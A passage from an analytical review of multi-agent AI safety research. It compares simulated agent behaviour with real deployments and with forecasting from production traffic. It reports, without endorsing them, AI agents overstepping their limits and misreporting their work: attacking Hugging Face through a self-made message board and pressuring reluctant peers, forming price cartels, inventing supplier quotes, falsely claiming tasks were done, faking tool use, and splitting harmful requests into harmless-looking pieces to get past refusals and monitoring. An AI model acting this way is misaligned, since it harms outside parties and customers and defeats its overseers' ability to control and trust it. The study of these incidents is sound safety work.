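| Independent | Yes | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | Yes | Yes | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Competitive | Yes | No | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Competitive | Yes | Yes | 18 | 52 | 48 |

The agents had the tool and permission to cross in all eight conditions, but they crossed only when the action was on the list. They did so most often when they also had a reason to compete and could read what they would gain.

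A few details make the zero counts less convincing. GLM-5 returned no text in about a third of its calls in two of the unlisted conditions, so some of its apparent restraint was a failure to respond. In an earlier trial set in a security team's incident queue, GLM-5 crossed in 1 of 10 episodes without the action on the list, although according to the paper's text no model did. Agents therefore do take unlisted actions, though this seems to be rare. Also, the agent that started behind did not finish its own release in any of the 1,247 episodes. It could have finished with perfect play, but in practice it had little to lose.

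Kanchi also reports and corrects a mistake in earlier experiments. The prompt for the "independent" reward had told agents that their reward depended on both scores, which gave the control group some of the incentive it was supposed to lack. One wrong sentence in a short prompt can invalidate a comparison in this way. With the corrected prompt, no agent crossed under the independent reward unless the prompt also stated the action's effect. Comparisons from before the correction still have the flaw.

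A minimal game normally lists every move and its payoff. Those features raised DeepSeek's crossings from 0 to 48 in the competitive condition. At a company, the harmful action may be one function among hundreds, with no stated payoff. A minimal game can therefore overstate how often agents misbehave, the opposite of the bias Reid and colleagues warn about. But a company can recreate the game's conditions by accident. Kanchi points out that software frameworks often list every available action by default, and that a careless manager may reward agents for beating each other.

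### Delegation and approval

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety*, studied pairs of agents in which a planner turns a request into steps and an executor carries them out. Earlier work had found that such pairs sometimes comply with harmful requests that a single model would refuse. These pairs divide the work between two agents, but the request may also be reworded before it reaches the executor, and the executor may be told that the planner has approved it. Liu, Yu and colleagues tried to separate the effects of these three changes.

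Liu and colleagues wrote 30 harmful requests in two versions, one blunt and one worded as routine office work. They measured how often the executor complied under five conditions, four of which give the following breakdown:

$$C_5 - C_1 = (C_2 - C_1) + (C_3 - C_2) + (C_5 - C_3)$$

$C_1$ is the compliance rate when the executor receives the blunt request directly, and $C_2$ is the rate when it receives the office version directly. For $C_3$, the planner turns the office version into steps, which reach the executor as an ordinary message. $C_5$ uses the same setup as $C_3$, but the executor also has instructions saying that the planner has validated and approved the task. In the remaining condition, the blunt request goes through the planner with the same approval.

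The table gives each difference in percentage points. The planner was Claude Haiku 4.5, or GPT-4o-mini when Claude was the executor.

| What changed | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording as routine work | +21 | +8 | +14 | +14 |
| Adding the planner | −23 | 0 | +4 | −9 |
| Stating that the planner approved | +2 | −17 | +11 | +16 |
| Total | 0 | −9 | +30 | +21 |

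Two large effects of the pipeline on GPT-4o-mini cancelled out, so a researcher who saw only the total would conclude that the pipeline has no effect on that model. Testing the executor alone can also mislead. Gemini complied least often with blunt requests, at 8.9 per cent, but its compliance reached 38.9 per cent in the full pipeline.

None of the 12 separate effects is significant after correction for the number of tests. When Liu and colleagues added 84 scenarios adapted from published benchmarks, wording had a clear effect on three models (16 points for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini, 24 for DeepSeek) and almost none on Claude. So the most reliable part of this "multi-agent" effect comes from wording, and a person who worded the request the same way could get the same result from a single model.

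The planner helped GPT-4o-mini mainly by refusing. In a follow-up with the blunt requests, GPT-4o-mini complied 6.3 per cent of the time when the planner refused and 78.6 per cent when the planner produced steps. Liu and colleagues suggest that the steps can make a request more dangerous. That may be true, but the planner probably also let through the requests that looked least harmful, which GPT-4o-mini would have accepted more often anyway.

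The statement of approval is easier to interpret because Liu and colleagues changed only the executor's instructions. When they told the executor to evaluate the task independently, compliance fell from 60 to 13 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and from 60 to 23 per cent for DeepSeek. A company can therefore introduce or remove much of the risk with one sentence in the instructions. The executors had no tools, so the study measured only what they would write. The exact rates are uncertain because a language model judged compliance, and two other judges counted fewer outputs as compliant. When one of those two judged a smaller sample, the effect of wording on GPT-4o-mini disappeared.

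### Memory and long runs

Memory lets early events influence later decisions, and long runs give agents time to adapt to each other. In *Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate*, Chen, Badshah and colleagues (2025) argue that most simulations exclude these effects because they use predefined tasks, closed environments and narrow measures of success. In a real setting, agents change their surroundings, which then affect the agents.

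The retailer could easily create such a loop. Suppose the promotions agent cuts prices every Friday and records in its notes that Friday sales are strong. Customers learn to wait for Fridays, so sales fall on other days. The stock agent treats this as weak demand and orders less. A pricing game with a fixed demand formula can't produce this loop, however long it runs, because past prices don't change how its customers buy.

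Chen and colleagues didn't test their argument with an experiment, and they aim to simulate whole societies that keep surprising their designers, with agents that invent new tasks and norms. A company forecasting its own system needs something more modest, such as simulated customers and rivals whose reactions match its sales records. Human checkpoints may also interrupt some loops, since Pan and colleagues found that most systems stop for a person within ten steps. But these checkpoints won't necessarily stop a loop that builds up over months in an agent's notes.

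Agents' behaviour can look better in a longer run, which is less expected than the reverse. In Anthropic's migration experiment, most conflicts with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours. Researchers who stopped after ten minutes would have seen sabotage and missed the truces that often followed. In the naming game, stopping early would have hidden the group's preference for one letter, which took many interactions to develop. Neither result separates the effect of memory from that of time. A cleaner comparison would run the same agents on the same sequence of tasks, once with their notes intact and once with the notes erased after each task.

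### Do agents in the wild vary more?

Anthropic expects deployed agents to behave less alike than the identical copies in its experiments, because they will have different contexts and run on different models. It didn't test this, but other experiments bear on both reasons.

Differences in context can make copies of a model behave differently. Changing a persona from a paragraph to a list was enough to make GPT-5.2 defect instead of cooperate. But many differences in context don't have this effect. Kanchi varied the details of the task, the order in which agents acted and which agent started behind, and Sonnet 4.5 still crossed in all 52 episodes of the condition with the strongest incentives. In the sepsis teams, each of the eight coders had a different module, but they still tended to neglect the safety of the whole program. The retailer's agents will do different things because they have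 different jobs, but they may still overlook the same problem.

Using different models seems to matter more, even if they come from the same company. In Kanchi's incident queue, Claude Sonnet 4.5 crossed in 9 of 10 episodes when the prompt listed the action and stated its effect. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 never crossed in their combined 100 episodes, which included the same conditions. Their stated reasons were usually harm or unfairness, and much less often the limits of their assignment. The samples are small. A model with a true crossing rate of 26 per cent would still have about a one in twenty chance of never crossing in ten episodes. Opus 5.5 may also have recognised the test.

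Such mixtures occur in practice. Pan and colleagues found that some teams keep an old model running beside its replacement because the new one breaks prompts and workflows written for the old one. But companies also combine models to give them different work, for example by sending simple tasks to a cheaper model. Two rival retailers could each use several models and still set prices with the same one. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 17 used closed models, and ten named Claude or GPT models. The market may therefore be less varied than one would expect from the number of models inside each system.

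Even where agents vary, variety doesn't by itself make a group safer. Liu and colleagues ran some executors with a planner of the same model as well as with the Claude planner. With a Gemini planner, Gemini's compliance rate was 66 points higher in the full pipeline than when it received the blunt request directly. With Claude as planner, it was 30 points higher. For DeepSeek, the increase was 41 points with its own model as planner and 21 with Claude. The mixed pairs probably had smaller increases because Claude was a more cautious planner. Liu and colleagues didn't test all 16 pairings of the four models, so it isn't clear how much a reckless planner would raise a cautious executor's compliance.

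Anthropic's expectation is thus plausible for groups that mix models, and weaker for groups of copies with different jobs.

### People at the checkpoints

Nearly all the systems in Pan and colleagues' survey serve people, and a person can stop an agent before its mistake spreads. People can also make things worse by giving two agents conflicting orders or approving a request without reading it. The experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues, Liu and colleagues and Kanchi had no human users, so they don't show whether people do more to help or to make things worse.

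Reid and colleagues point out that a company may watch its agents more closely during a pilot than it intends to later, and that the extra supervision can hide coordination problems that appear once it is reduced. A pilot could therefore give a more optimistic forecast than a simulation, even though it is more realistic in most ways.

The closest evidence on checkpoints comes from tests of automated ones. Kanchi revised the incident queue so that both agents could meet their deadlines if they followed the rules. Without a checkpoint, Sonnet 4.5 crossed in 27 of 40 episodes, and the other agent missed its deadline in 15 episodes. The figures for DeepSeek were 24 and 14. Kanchi then tried two kinds of checkpoint, a program that blocked any action on an incident assigned to someone else and a language model that judged each action in advance. Each stopped every crossing and reduced missed deadlines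 to at most one.

The agents could still jump the queue by exaggerating the severity of their own incident. This happened only a few times, but neither checkpoint stopped it, because each agent was acting on its own incident. The retailer's manager could have the same problem. If she sees a request for a 12 per cent price rise with a note that stock is nearly gone, she can refuse the request, but she can't tell that the note is false unless she checks the warehouse.

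### Why the effects don't add up

Measuring the effect of each component separately and adding the results may not predict what happens when the retailer combines them. In Kanchi's experiment, with the action listed, the competitive reward alone produced 20 crossings for Sonnet 4.5, and stating the action's effect alone produced 3. The sum is 23, but the two together produced 52. For DeepSeek, the sum is 9, but the two together produced 48. Each change does little alone because the agent needs both a reason to compete and a way to see how to act on it.

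Adding realism therefore doesn't always shift results in the same direction, and the effect of any addition depends on what is already there. Suppose the retailer's policy forbids matching a rival's price, and the agents obey it in every test. The retailer then adds a tool that lists possible prices and the expected profit for each, with the rival's price at the top. The agents would look safe if tested with the policy but without the tool, and might appear to collude if tested with the tool in a five-line game. To find out whether the agents still obey the policy, the retailer has to test the policy and the tool together, and test again when it adds the next tool.

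## Do real deployments show what the simulations showed?

The best evidence about the retailer's agents would come from companies that have deployed groups of agents and reported what happened, but few have done so. The public record consists mostly of some small shops that Anthropic ran with AI staff, a market in which agents traded on behalf of Anthropic employees, and several security incidents. Each has a rough counterpart among the simulations.

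| Simulated finding | Field case | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of Claude with no task drift into spiritual talk | Manager and shopkeeper agents in Project Vend | Agreement |
| Rival sellers form cartels in Vending-Bench Arena | Trades in Project Deal | No usable data |
| A seller in the same simulation pays almost no refunds | Shop agents in Project Vend | Disagreement, but between different models |
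| Copies of a model make the same move | OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident | Agreement, though the agents also influenced each other |
| Bad ideas spread between agents but are easy to stop | The Hugging Face incident | Agreement on the spread, no usable data on stopping it |
| Harmful requests get through when they look like routine work | A hacking group's use of Claude in 2025 | Agreement |

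"Agreement" means only that the same kind of behaviour appeared in both simulations and real deployments. None of the field cases gives a rate that can be compared with a simulated one.

### Two agents alone at night

Anthropic's 2025 system card for its Claude 4 models, a published report on tests of the models, describes conversations between two copies of Claude that had no task except to answer each other. This is about as minimal as a simulation can be. The conversations tended to drift towards spiritual themes, a pattern Anthropic called the "spiritual bliss attractor state".

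Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes something similar in a working business. An agent called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, and later others in New York and London, with real stock and paying customers. In the project's second phase, Claudius reported to a manager agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and decided whether to allow discounts. The two agents had their own chat channel for discussing strategy. Staff sometimes woke up to find that the agents had spent the whole night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence".

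This is the most persuasive agreement in the table. The system card came first, and the shop differed from its set-up in nearly every respect. The shop's agents had jobs, tools, targets and real money to manage, yet they still drifted when left alone overnight. The models were closely related, as the shop ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later on Sonnet 4.5. But Anthropic noted the resemblance only afterwards, in a footnote, so nobody had made a prediction in advance that could have been wrong. Anthropic also doesn't report on how many nights the agents drifted.

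Anthropic eventually curbed the behaviour with firmer prompts. A test without a system prompt can reveal such a tendency, but not how easily a company could suppress it. The retailer should watch for the same behaviour if two of its agents share a model and a channel and have no tasks after closing time.

### Ruthless sellers and generous shopkeepers

Vending-Bench Arena is a simulation by Andon Labs, which also helped Anthropic build Project Vend. Several models each run a vending business, compete with each other, and try to finish with as much money as possible. The simulation is similar to the five-line pricing game but much more detailed, with suppliers, customers and refunds.

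Some Claude models behaved badly in the Vending-Bench simulation. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 planned to make a competitor depend on it for wholesale supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. It also told a supplier about a cheaper quote that didn't exist. Against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to initiate price collusion, and in Andon Labs' other business simulations it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes similar conduct by Opus 5, which noted that price-fixing could break US antitrust law but later proposed price floors anyway. Opus 5 also broke 11 truces with its competitors, compared with two for the GPT model and one for Kimi. The broken truces may have helped customers, since a cartel can't keep prices high for long if its members keep cheating.

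There is almost no field evidence on cartels. In Project Deal, Claude agents traded with each other on behalf of Anthropic's employees. But a cartel needs the same sellers to meet repeatedly in the market for the same product, and people selling their own belongings rarely do, so finding no cartels there would be weak evidence that agents don't form them. Project Vend doesn't provide evidence either, because one agent ran all the shops.

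In Project Vend, the agent Seymour Cash was much more lenient with real customers than Opus 5 was with simulated ones in the Arena. Seymour Cash cut discounts by about 80 per cent and halved the number of free items, but it also tripled refunds and doubled store credits. It approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Opus 5 paid its simulated customers 8.54 dollars in refunds across six runs.

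The environment and the model are more likely explanations for this difference than the instructions. Willison, in a blog post also called *Project Vend*, quotes part of the first shop agent's system prompt, which told it to "generate profits" and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. That goal is close to the one in the simulation, but the agent lost money and sold tungsten cubes at a loss when employees talked it into it. The shop's customers were Anthropic's own staff, who chatted with the agent and enjoyed testing it, and the shop used older models than the ones that formed cartels. Because both the environment and the model differed, the comparison can't separate their effects.

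Anthropic has evidence that training affects how its models behave. According to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*, the company trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and resistance to adversarial agents, but dropped that component for Opus 4.8 because it had contributed to misbehaviour. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) then found none of the deception and power-seeking that it had seen in Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less than its predecessors did, so Anderson overstates the change when he writes that the bad behaviours, cartels included, disappeared. The deception returned with Fable 5, so either Anthropic reintroduced something like the old training or the behaviour also has other causes.

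Either way, behaviour in the same simulation changed sharply from one model release to the next. A retailer that reads about cartels in Vending-Bench Arena should first check which model formed them.

The omitted training also seems to have had a benefit. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's system card, reports that the model became somewhat worse at handling prompt injections (hostile instructions hidden in text that an agent reads) and adversarial situations, and suggests that the omission caused this. Claudius badly needed resistance to manipulation. One employee persuaded it, with no evidence, that a whole department had voted to call its manager "Big Dawg", and it ended up announcing that another employee, Mihir, was now the chief executive. Someone who had watched only the Arena would have asked for less training against manipulation, when Claudius needed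 more to run the shop.

A better real-world comparison with the simulation may become available. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven real vending machines with six language models, more than 500 users and over 14,000 dollars in sales. The company monitors them for deception, power-seeking and scams. The report predates the models that formed the cartels, but monitoring newer models in the same way would allow a direct comparison.

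### Copies that act alike

Seymour Cash, the manager, was supposed to correct the mistakes of Claudius, the shopkeeper, but both ran on the same model. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price set in advance, neither agent saw a problem, and Cash called the idea brilliant. A staff member then told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Anthropic concludes that the manager shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots. The case is small, but it is closer to the retailer's situation than anything else in the record, because one agent was checking another's ordinary work.

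The best-known field case is much larger and less ordinary. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), of the AI safety research organisations METR and Redwood Research, investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered an improvised message board and sent each other over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly because they hoped to learn how the benchmark scored its tasks.

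Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they wanted to help their "peers" and thought the results would be useful to everyone. This fits Anthropic's laboratory finding that when one copy of a model makes a bad decision, many others will probably make it too. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more. These agents had many different tasks and ran on more than one model, yet nearly all of them joined.

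The 90 per cent figure describes only agents that had already found the board, usually after they had begun looking for ways to cheat. If "tens of thousands" means 20,000, the attackers made up 3.5 per cent of all the agents. But that isn't the share that joined after seeing the board, because most of the others probably never saw it. The analysis covers only agents that used the board at some point, so it can't show how they differed from the rest.

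OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, or 22 per cent. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93 per cent were among those 198. The behaviour therefore mostly occurred when an agent had a task it couldn't complete and no acceptable way to stop. A simulation in which every task has a solution would probably have missed it. The retailer could check how often its own agents face such tasks, for example when it tells them to clear old stock without lowering the price.

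The incident also differed from the laboratory results in how well the agents coordinated. In Anthropic's experiments, similar agents often got in each other's way, and Anthropic suggested that a shared forum might help. The Hugging Face agents made themselves a forum, and it helped. They divided the work, with one coordinator handing out hundreds of assignments, and developed conventions for telling each other to wait. Some agents still ignored requests to pause, but the group achieved things that Wijk and colleagues think a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have. Because a forum makes agents better at whatever they are trying to do, its value depends on their goal.

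At least one agent refused to take any part after it worked out what another agent was doing and called it malicious, according to a passage quoted in a comment on the LessWrong page for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*.

### Did the idea spread, or did each agent have it?

If 700 agents do the same thing, they may have influenced each other or each reached the same conclusion alone. A company could stop the first by filtering messages, but not the second, which doesn't depend on messages.

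Anderson cites a laboratory study by Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) of how misaligned ideas spread between agents, which found the risk easy to mitigate at present. He adds that this result may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate realistic spread, since researchers have to guess which ideas would emerge and catch on in a real group. He also mentions work by Weckbecker and colleagues (2026) on subliminal associations between agents, which would be much harder to filter.

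The Hugging Face incident contains clear signs that agents influenced one another. Agents that expected to fail their own tasks volunteered for experiments that could ruin their remaining chance of success, because the results would help the group. Other agents acted as recruiters and pressed them to take part. An agent pursuing only its own score would have had no reason to volunteer, so similarity between the agents can't explain this behaviour. In another case, an agent paused after noting that its task didn't cover harm to real infrastructure. A second agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI gives this as an example of how agents could manipulate one another, because they didn't consistently distrust goals from their peers.

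But there are equally clear signs that the agents didn't need to learn the idea from each other. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the internal service that held an earlier message board, which erased the board's contents. By 8 July the agents had made a new one. Unless some of them had kept notes elsewhere, they can't have got the idea from the old messages. OpenAI also found that unauthorised communication had become more common over the course of a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident. It believes this began as a side effect of training agents to work in teams. So the model seems to have had the tendency before any agent read the board, and filtering the messages would have slowed the attack without removing its cause.

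Anthropic tested part of this in a simplified replica of the Hugging Face case, which it describes in a September 2026 assessment of its own security incidents. A model received a task that it couldn't complete honestly, and it could come across a board where other agents had left notes on how to attack a simulated Hugging Face. Eight Claude models never attacked in any version, so reading the idea was evidently not enough to make them attack. Anthropic also tested a variant of Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately made more prone to reward hacking, which means getting a high score in ways the developer didn't intend. That variant attacked in 38 per cent of runs.

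This gives limited support to the view that training mattered more than contagion. The notes on the board were fixed, so no peer could argue with a reluctant agent or set it a deadline. The ordinary models may also have held back because they recognised a simulation. None of the nine was an OpenAI model, so the zeros don't show that the replica would have failed to predict the original incident. OpenAI could test this by running its own model in the replica.

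The incident also doesn't test the claim that bad ideas are easy to stop, because, as Anderson notes, OpenAI had intentionally disabled its monitoring systems for these evaluations and had reduced the models' tendency to refuse cyber tasks.

### Between the laboratory and production

Several other cases fall between minimal-prompt simulations and production deployments. In the one closest to the laboratory, *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers gave agents email accounts, a chat server, file storage, lasting memory and the ability to run commands. Twenty AI researchers then interacted with the agents for two weeks, some normally and some as attackers. The paper's eleven case studies include agents that obeyed people who weren't their owners, leaked sensitive information and passed unsafe practices on to each other. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state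 of the system showed it hadn't. The paper also describes some failed attacks, which incident reports seldom do. But AI researchers looking for weaknesses are unusual users, and eleven selected cases can't show how often a normal user would encounter these problems.

In tests that the UK AI Security Institute disclosed in August 2026, Claude Mythos 5 affected people outside the laboratory. Anderson writes that the model pressured the maintainer of an open-source project to accept harmful code. Copies of the model in separate runs also coordinated through public code repositories and used accounts that other copies had created. Like the Hugging Face case, this shows agents cooperating without authorisation, but the agents came from a different developer. Anderson suspects that both companies train models to work with subagents, which would make the two cases less independent than they look.

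In one real deployment, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a hacking group known as GTG-1002 used Claude for espionage. According to Anderson, the group had Claude split the campaign into tasks that looked harmless and pass them to other copies of itself, which got past both the model's refusals and Anthropic's monitoring. Liu and colleagues had found a similar weakness in the laboratory, where several models accepted harmful requests more often when they were worded like office work. This agreement is unsurprising, since attackers keep using whatever methods work.

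Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, has a large number of agents with different owners, models and histories interacting in public. However, people can write posts through their agents' accounts or tell an agent what to post. An observer who sees a thousand agents discussing a new religion can't tell whether the agents converged on it or a few owners started it as a joke. Moltbook's environment is real, while the pricing game's is sparse, but only in the pricing game does the researcher know the full prompt. Until somebody can separate the posts that people wrote or ordered from the rest, findings about Moltbook should be classed as "no usable data" for claims about what agents do by themselves.

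| Case | What the agents could affect | Who created the situations |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing game | A score | The researcher |
| *Agents of Chaos* | Live accounts and files in a laboratory | Twenty AI researchers, some acting as attackers |
| UK AI Security Institute tests | Public code and at least one outside person | Testers, on a cybersecurity task |
| Hugging Face incident | Systems at OpenAI, Hugging Face and other outside parties | A benchmark with many apparently impossible tasks |
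| Moltbook | Public posts | Owners, to an unknown extent |
| GTG-1002 | The hackers' targets | The hackers |
| Project Vend | Stock, money and customers | Office staff, some of them mischievous |

Across the cases, the consequences (second column) become realistic faster than the tasks (third column). The Hugging Face incident had real consequences, but few companies give an agent an impossible hacking task and a very large budget for reasoning. Project Vend, a lunchroom shop that handed out too many refunds, had far lower stakes but much more typical work, so it is probably the better guide for the retailer.

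Even Project Vend changed while Anthropic watched it. The shop became profitable after it got better tools, better prompts and newer models, but its customers had also begun to tire of pressing it for discounts. Anthropic eventually handed the agent over to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who found new ways to get things for free. A simulation calibrated to the office customers after they lost interest would have been wrong about how the reporters behaved.

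### Incidents have no denominator

People hear about an incident because it is striking. The report details what went wrong but includes little about the times when nothing did. In the prevalence formula, an incident shows that the rate $p_s$ was above zero in some situation $s$, but the weight $w_s$ remains unknown.

Anthropic's September assessment is unusual in reporting how many transcripts the company searched. It covers four incidents in which Claude models got into outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The agents were working alone, so the incidents aren't evidence about groups, but incidents of any kind can be compared with the number of transcripts searched. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought the model might have had internet access, and found three incidents, comprising six runs. In August, it found a fourth incident, a single run,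 among transcripts that the first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Anthropic also built a simulated version of the worst incident, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time.

| Set of runs | Harmful runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated version of the worst incident, Mythos 5 | – | About 80 per cent |
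| Transcripts with suspected internet access | 6 of 141,000 | About 1 in 23,500 |
| All transcripts in the wider search | 7 of 481 million | About 1 in 69 million |

The last two rates differ by a factor of about 3,000, although they describe nearly the same events. The search covered evaluations, training runs and internal logs, so neither is the rate for customers. The simulated rate applies only to an agent already in that predicament, so it doesn't contradict them. Quoting one of these rates without its denominator could make the same model look either harmless or alarming.

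Comparisons with the laboratory are also distorted because outsiders may never hear of incidents that do no visible damage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board. They decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. By OpenAI's account, an internal team had already seen such activity in late May, but the leaders who handled an outage in early July didn't know about the board. If the agents had never got into another company's systems, outsiders might not have heard of the board. There may well be others that no one can include in the comparison.

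The first explanation of a real incident can also be wrong. In July 2026, Anthropic said that its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they thought the targets were simulated, but it withdrew that account in September. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, but when Anthropic replayed parts of the run with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model was reasoning its way to a convenient conclusion, and says it shouldn't have relied so heavily on what the model wrote about its own beliefs. A researcher who had counted the July explanation as agreeing with a laboratory study of evaluation awareness would now have to revise that finding.

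The outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident was much better than relying on OpenAI alone, but it was narrow. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. They spent six days at its offices, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though the investigators write that they disclosed any important removals. Their remit excluded the earlier training, which may explain most of the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misconduct, and accepts that this could take weeks or months.

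Agreement is also easy to find in hindsight. Researchers have published so many simulations of agents that collude, fight, conform and deceive that almost any incident will resemble one of them. Anderson writes that nobody should call the recent incidents unanticipated, because earlier papers had warned of rogue swarms and collusion. Yet one of the investigators was surprised, as she writes in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. They can both be right, because the warnings described a type of failure but not which models would show it, under what conditions, or how soon. Anthropic didn't anticipate its four incidents from its pre-release audits either. It had never tested a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution.

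The Hugging Face attack involved 700 agents, but that number shouldn't carry too much weight. The agents shared a message board and a benchmark and were active over the same few days in July, so Brunswik would count them as roughly one situation.

Cases where a deployment contradicts a simulation are the hardest to find. Suppose a simulation predicts that migration agents will sabotage each other, and fifty companies then run such agents for a year without any trouble. That would be strong evidence against the simulation as a forecast, but none of the companies would publish a report about it. The table of matches is therefore biased towards agreement. Correcting this bias would require a sample of ordinary deployments chosen before anyone knew how their agents had behaved.

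## Can real traffic be used to predict behaviour before release?

Incident reports cover the few interactions that went wrong. To estimate how often a model will misbehave, a company needs a sample of ordinary interactions, which it can take from its logs if it already runs an older model. OpenAI uses such logs to forecast how a new model will behave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, called deployment simulation, and compares its forecasts with the model's behaviour after release. The main test concerns ChatGPT, not groups of agents, but it is the most direct evidence so far on whether a simulation can predict how often a behaviour occurs in production.

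### How deployment simulation works

Suppose a company has deployed model Y and wants to know how model X would behave in its place. The method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with Y. Keep each conversation up to and including that message (the prefix) and delete the rest.
2. Have X write the next response to each prefix, in conditions as close to production as possible.
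3. Search these responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. For each kind, write instructions for a grader, a language model that labels responses. Freeze the instructions and count the labels. The resulting rate is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with X and compare.

Williams and colleagues write $r_c(X \to Y)$ for the rate of behaviour $c$ when model X answers conversation prefixes from model Y's deployment, and $r_c(X)$ for the actual rate once X is released.

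For example, GPT-5.2 produced hateful content in 17.9 of every 100,000 responses. When GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from GPT-5.2's conversations, the rate was 25.1, so the forecast was an increase. After release, the rate was 39.0. The forecast therefore had the right direction but was too low. Williams and colleagues measure the size of such a miss by the symmetric multiplicative error, which treats a twofold overestimate and a twofold underestimate alike:

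$$\max\left(\frac{r_c(X \to Y)}{r_c(X)}, \frac{r_c(X)}{r_c(X \to Y)}\right) = \frac{39.0}{25.1} \approx 1.55$$

A perfect forecast scores 1. Simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 gives 39.0/17.9, or about 2.2.

The first step samples at random, as Brunswik asked. This supplies all the weights $w_s$ in the prevalence formula without anyone having to list the situations.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

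Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about tools. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts before release, improved the simulation afterwards, and filed new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The final forecasts were therefore blind, but not made entirely before release.

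The first test of deployment simulation was whether it could predict which behaviours would become more or less common. The baseline was "challenging prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 comparable cases where the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92 per cent) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54 per cent).

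This somewhat overstates the advantage of real traffic. In three of the six cases that the challenging prompts got wrong, they had produced no extremist content from either model, so they predicted no change. Without those three cases, real traffic was right in 9 out of 10 and the challenging prompts in 7 out of 10. Nobody knows before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5, so the comparison across all 27 comparable cases also matters. There, real traffic was right in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16.

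The forecast and realised rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, mostly because some behaviours are always far more common than others. In the published rates for GPT-5.4 alone, the realised rates have a correlation of about 0.88 with the simulation's forecasts and about 0.87 with the previous model's rates.

The registered test of accuracy was harder, because the simulation had to predict better than the assumption that nothing would change. It did so in 11 of the 20 categories but not on average (p = 0.66). The table shows some of the categories, with rates per 100,000 responses.

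| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, realised | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, realised | Error of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, almost exactly as the simulation predicted. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted that this behaviour would nearly disappear, but it became three times as common.

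The simulation gave a better estimate than the previous rate in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the 9 where they changed less. Some of this difference is inevitable, because assuming no change works well when little changes. But a company mostly wants to know about large changes, so the method seems useful as a warning even though its estimates are no better overall than the previous rates.

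Calculator hacking also gives the only evidence on whether the third step works. It was new in GPT-5.1, and the automated search would have found it before that model's release. But this is one fairly common behaviour, found in hindsight, so it doesn't show how many others the search would miss.

### Why the largest errors occurred

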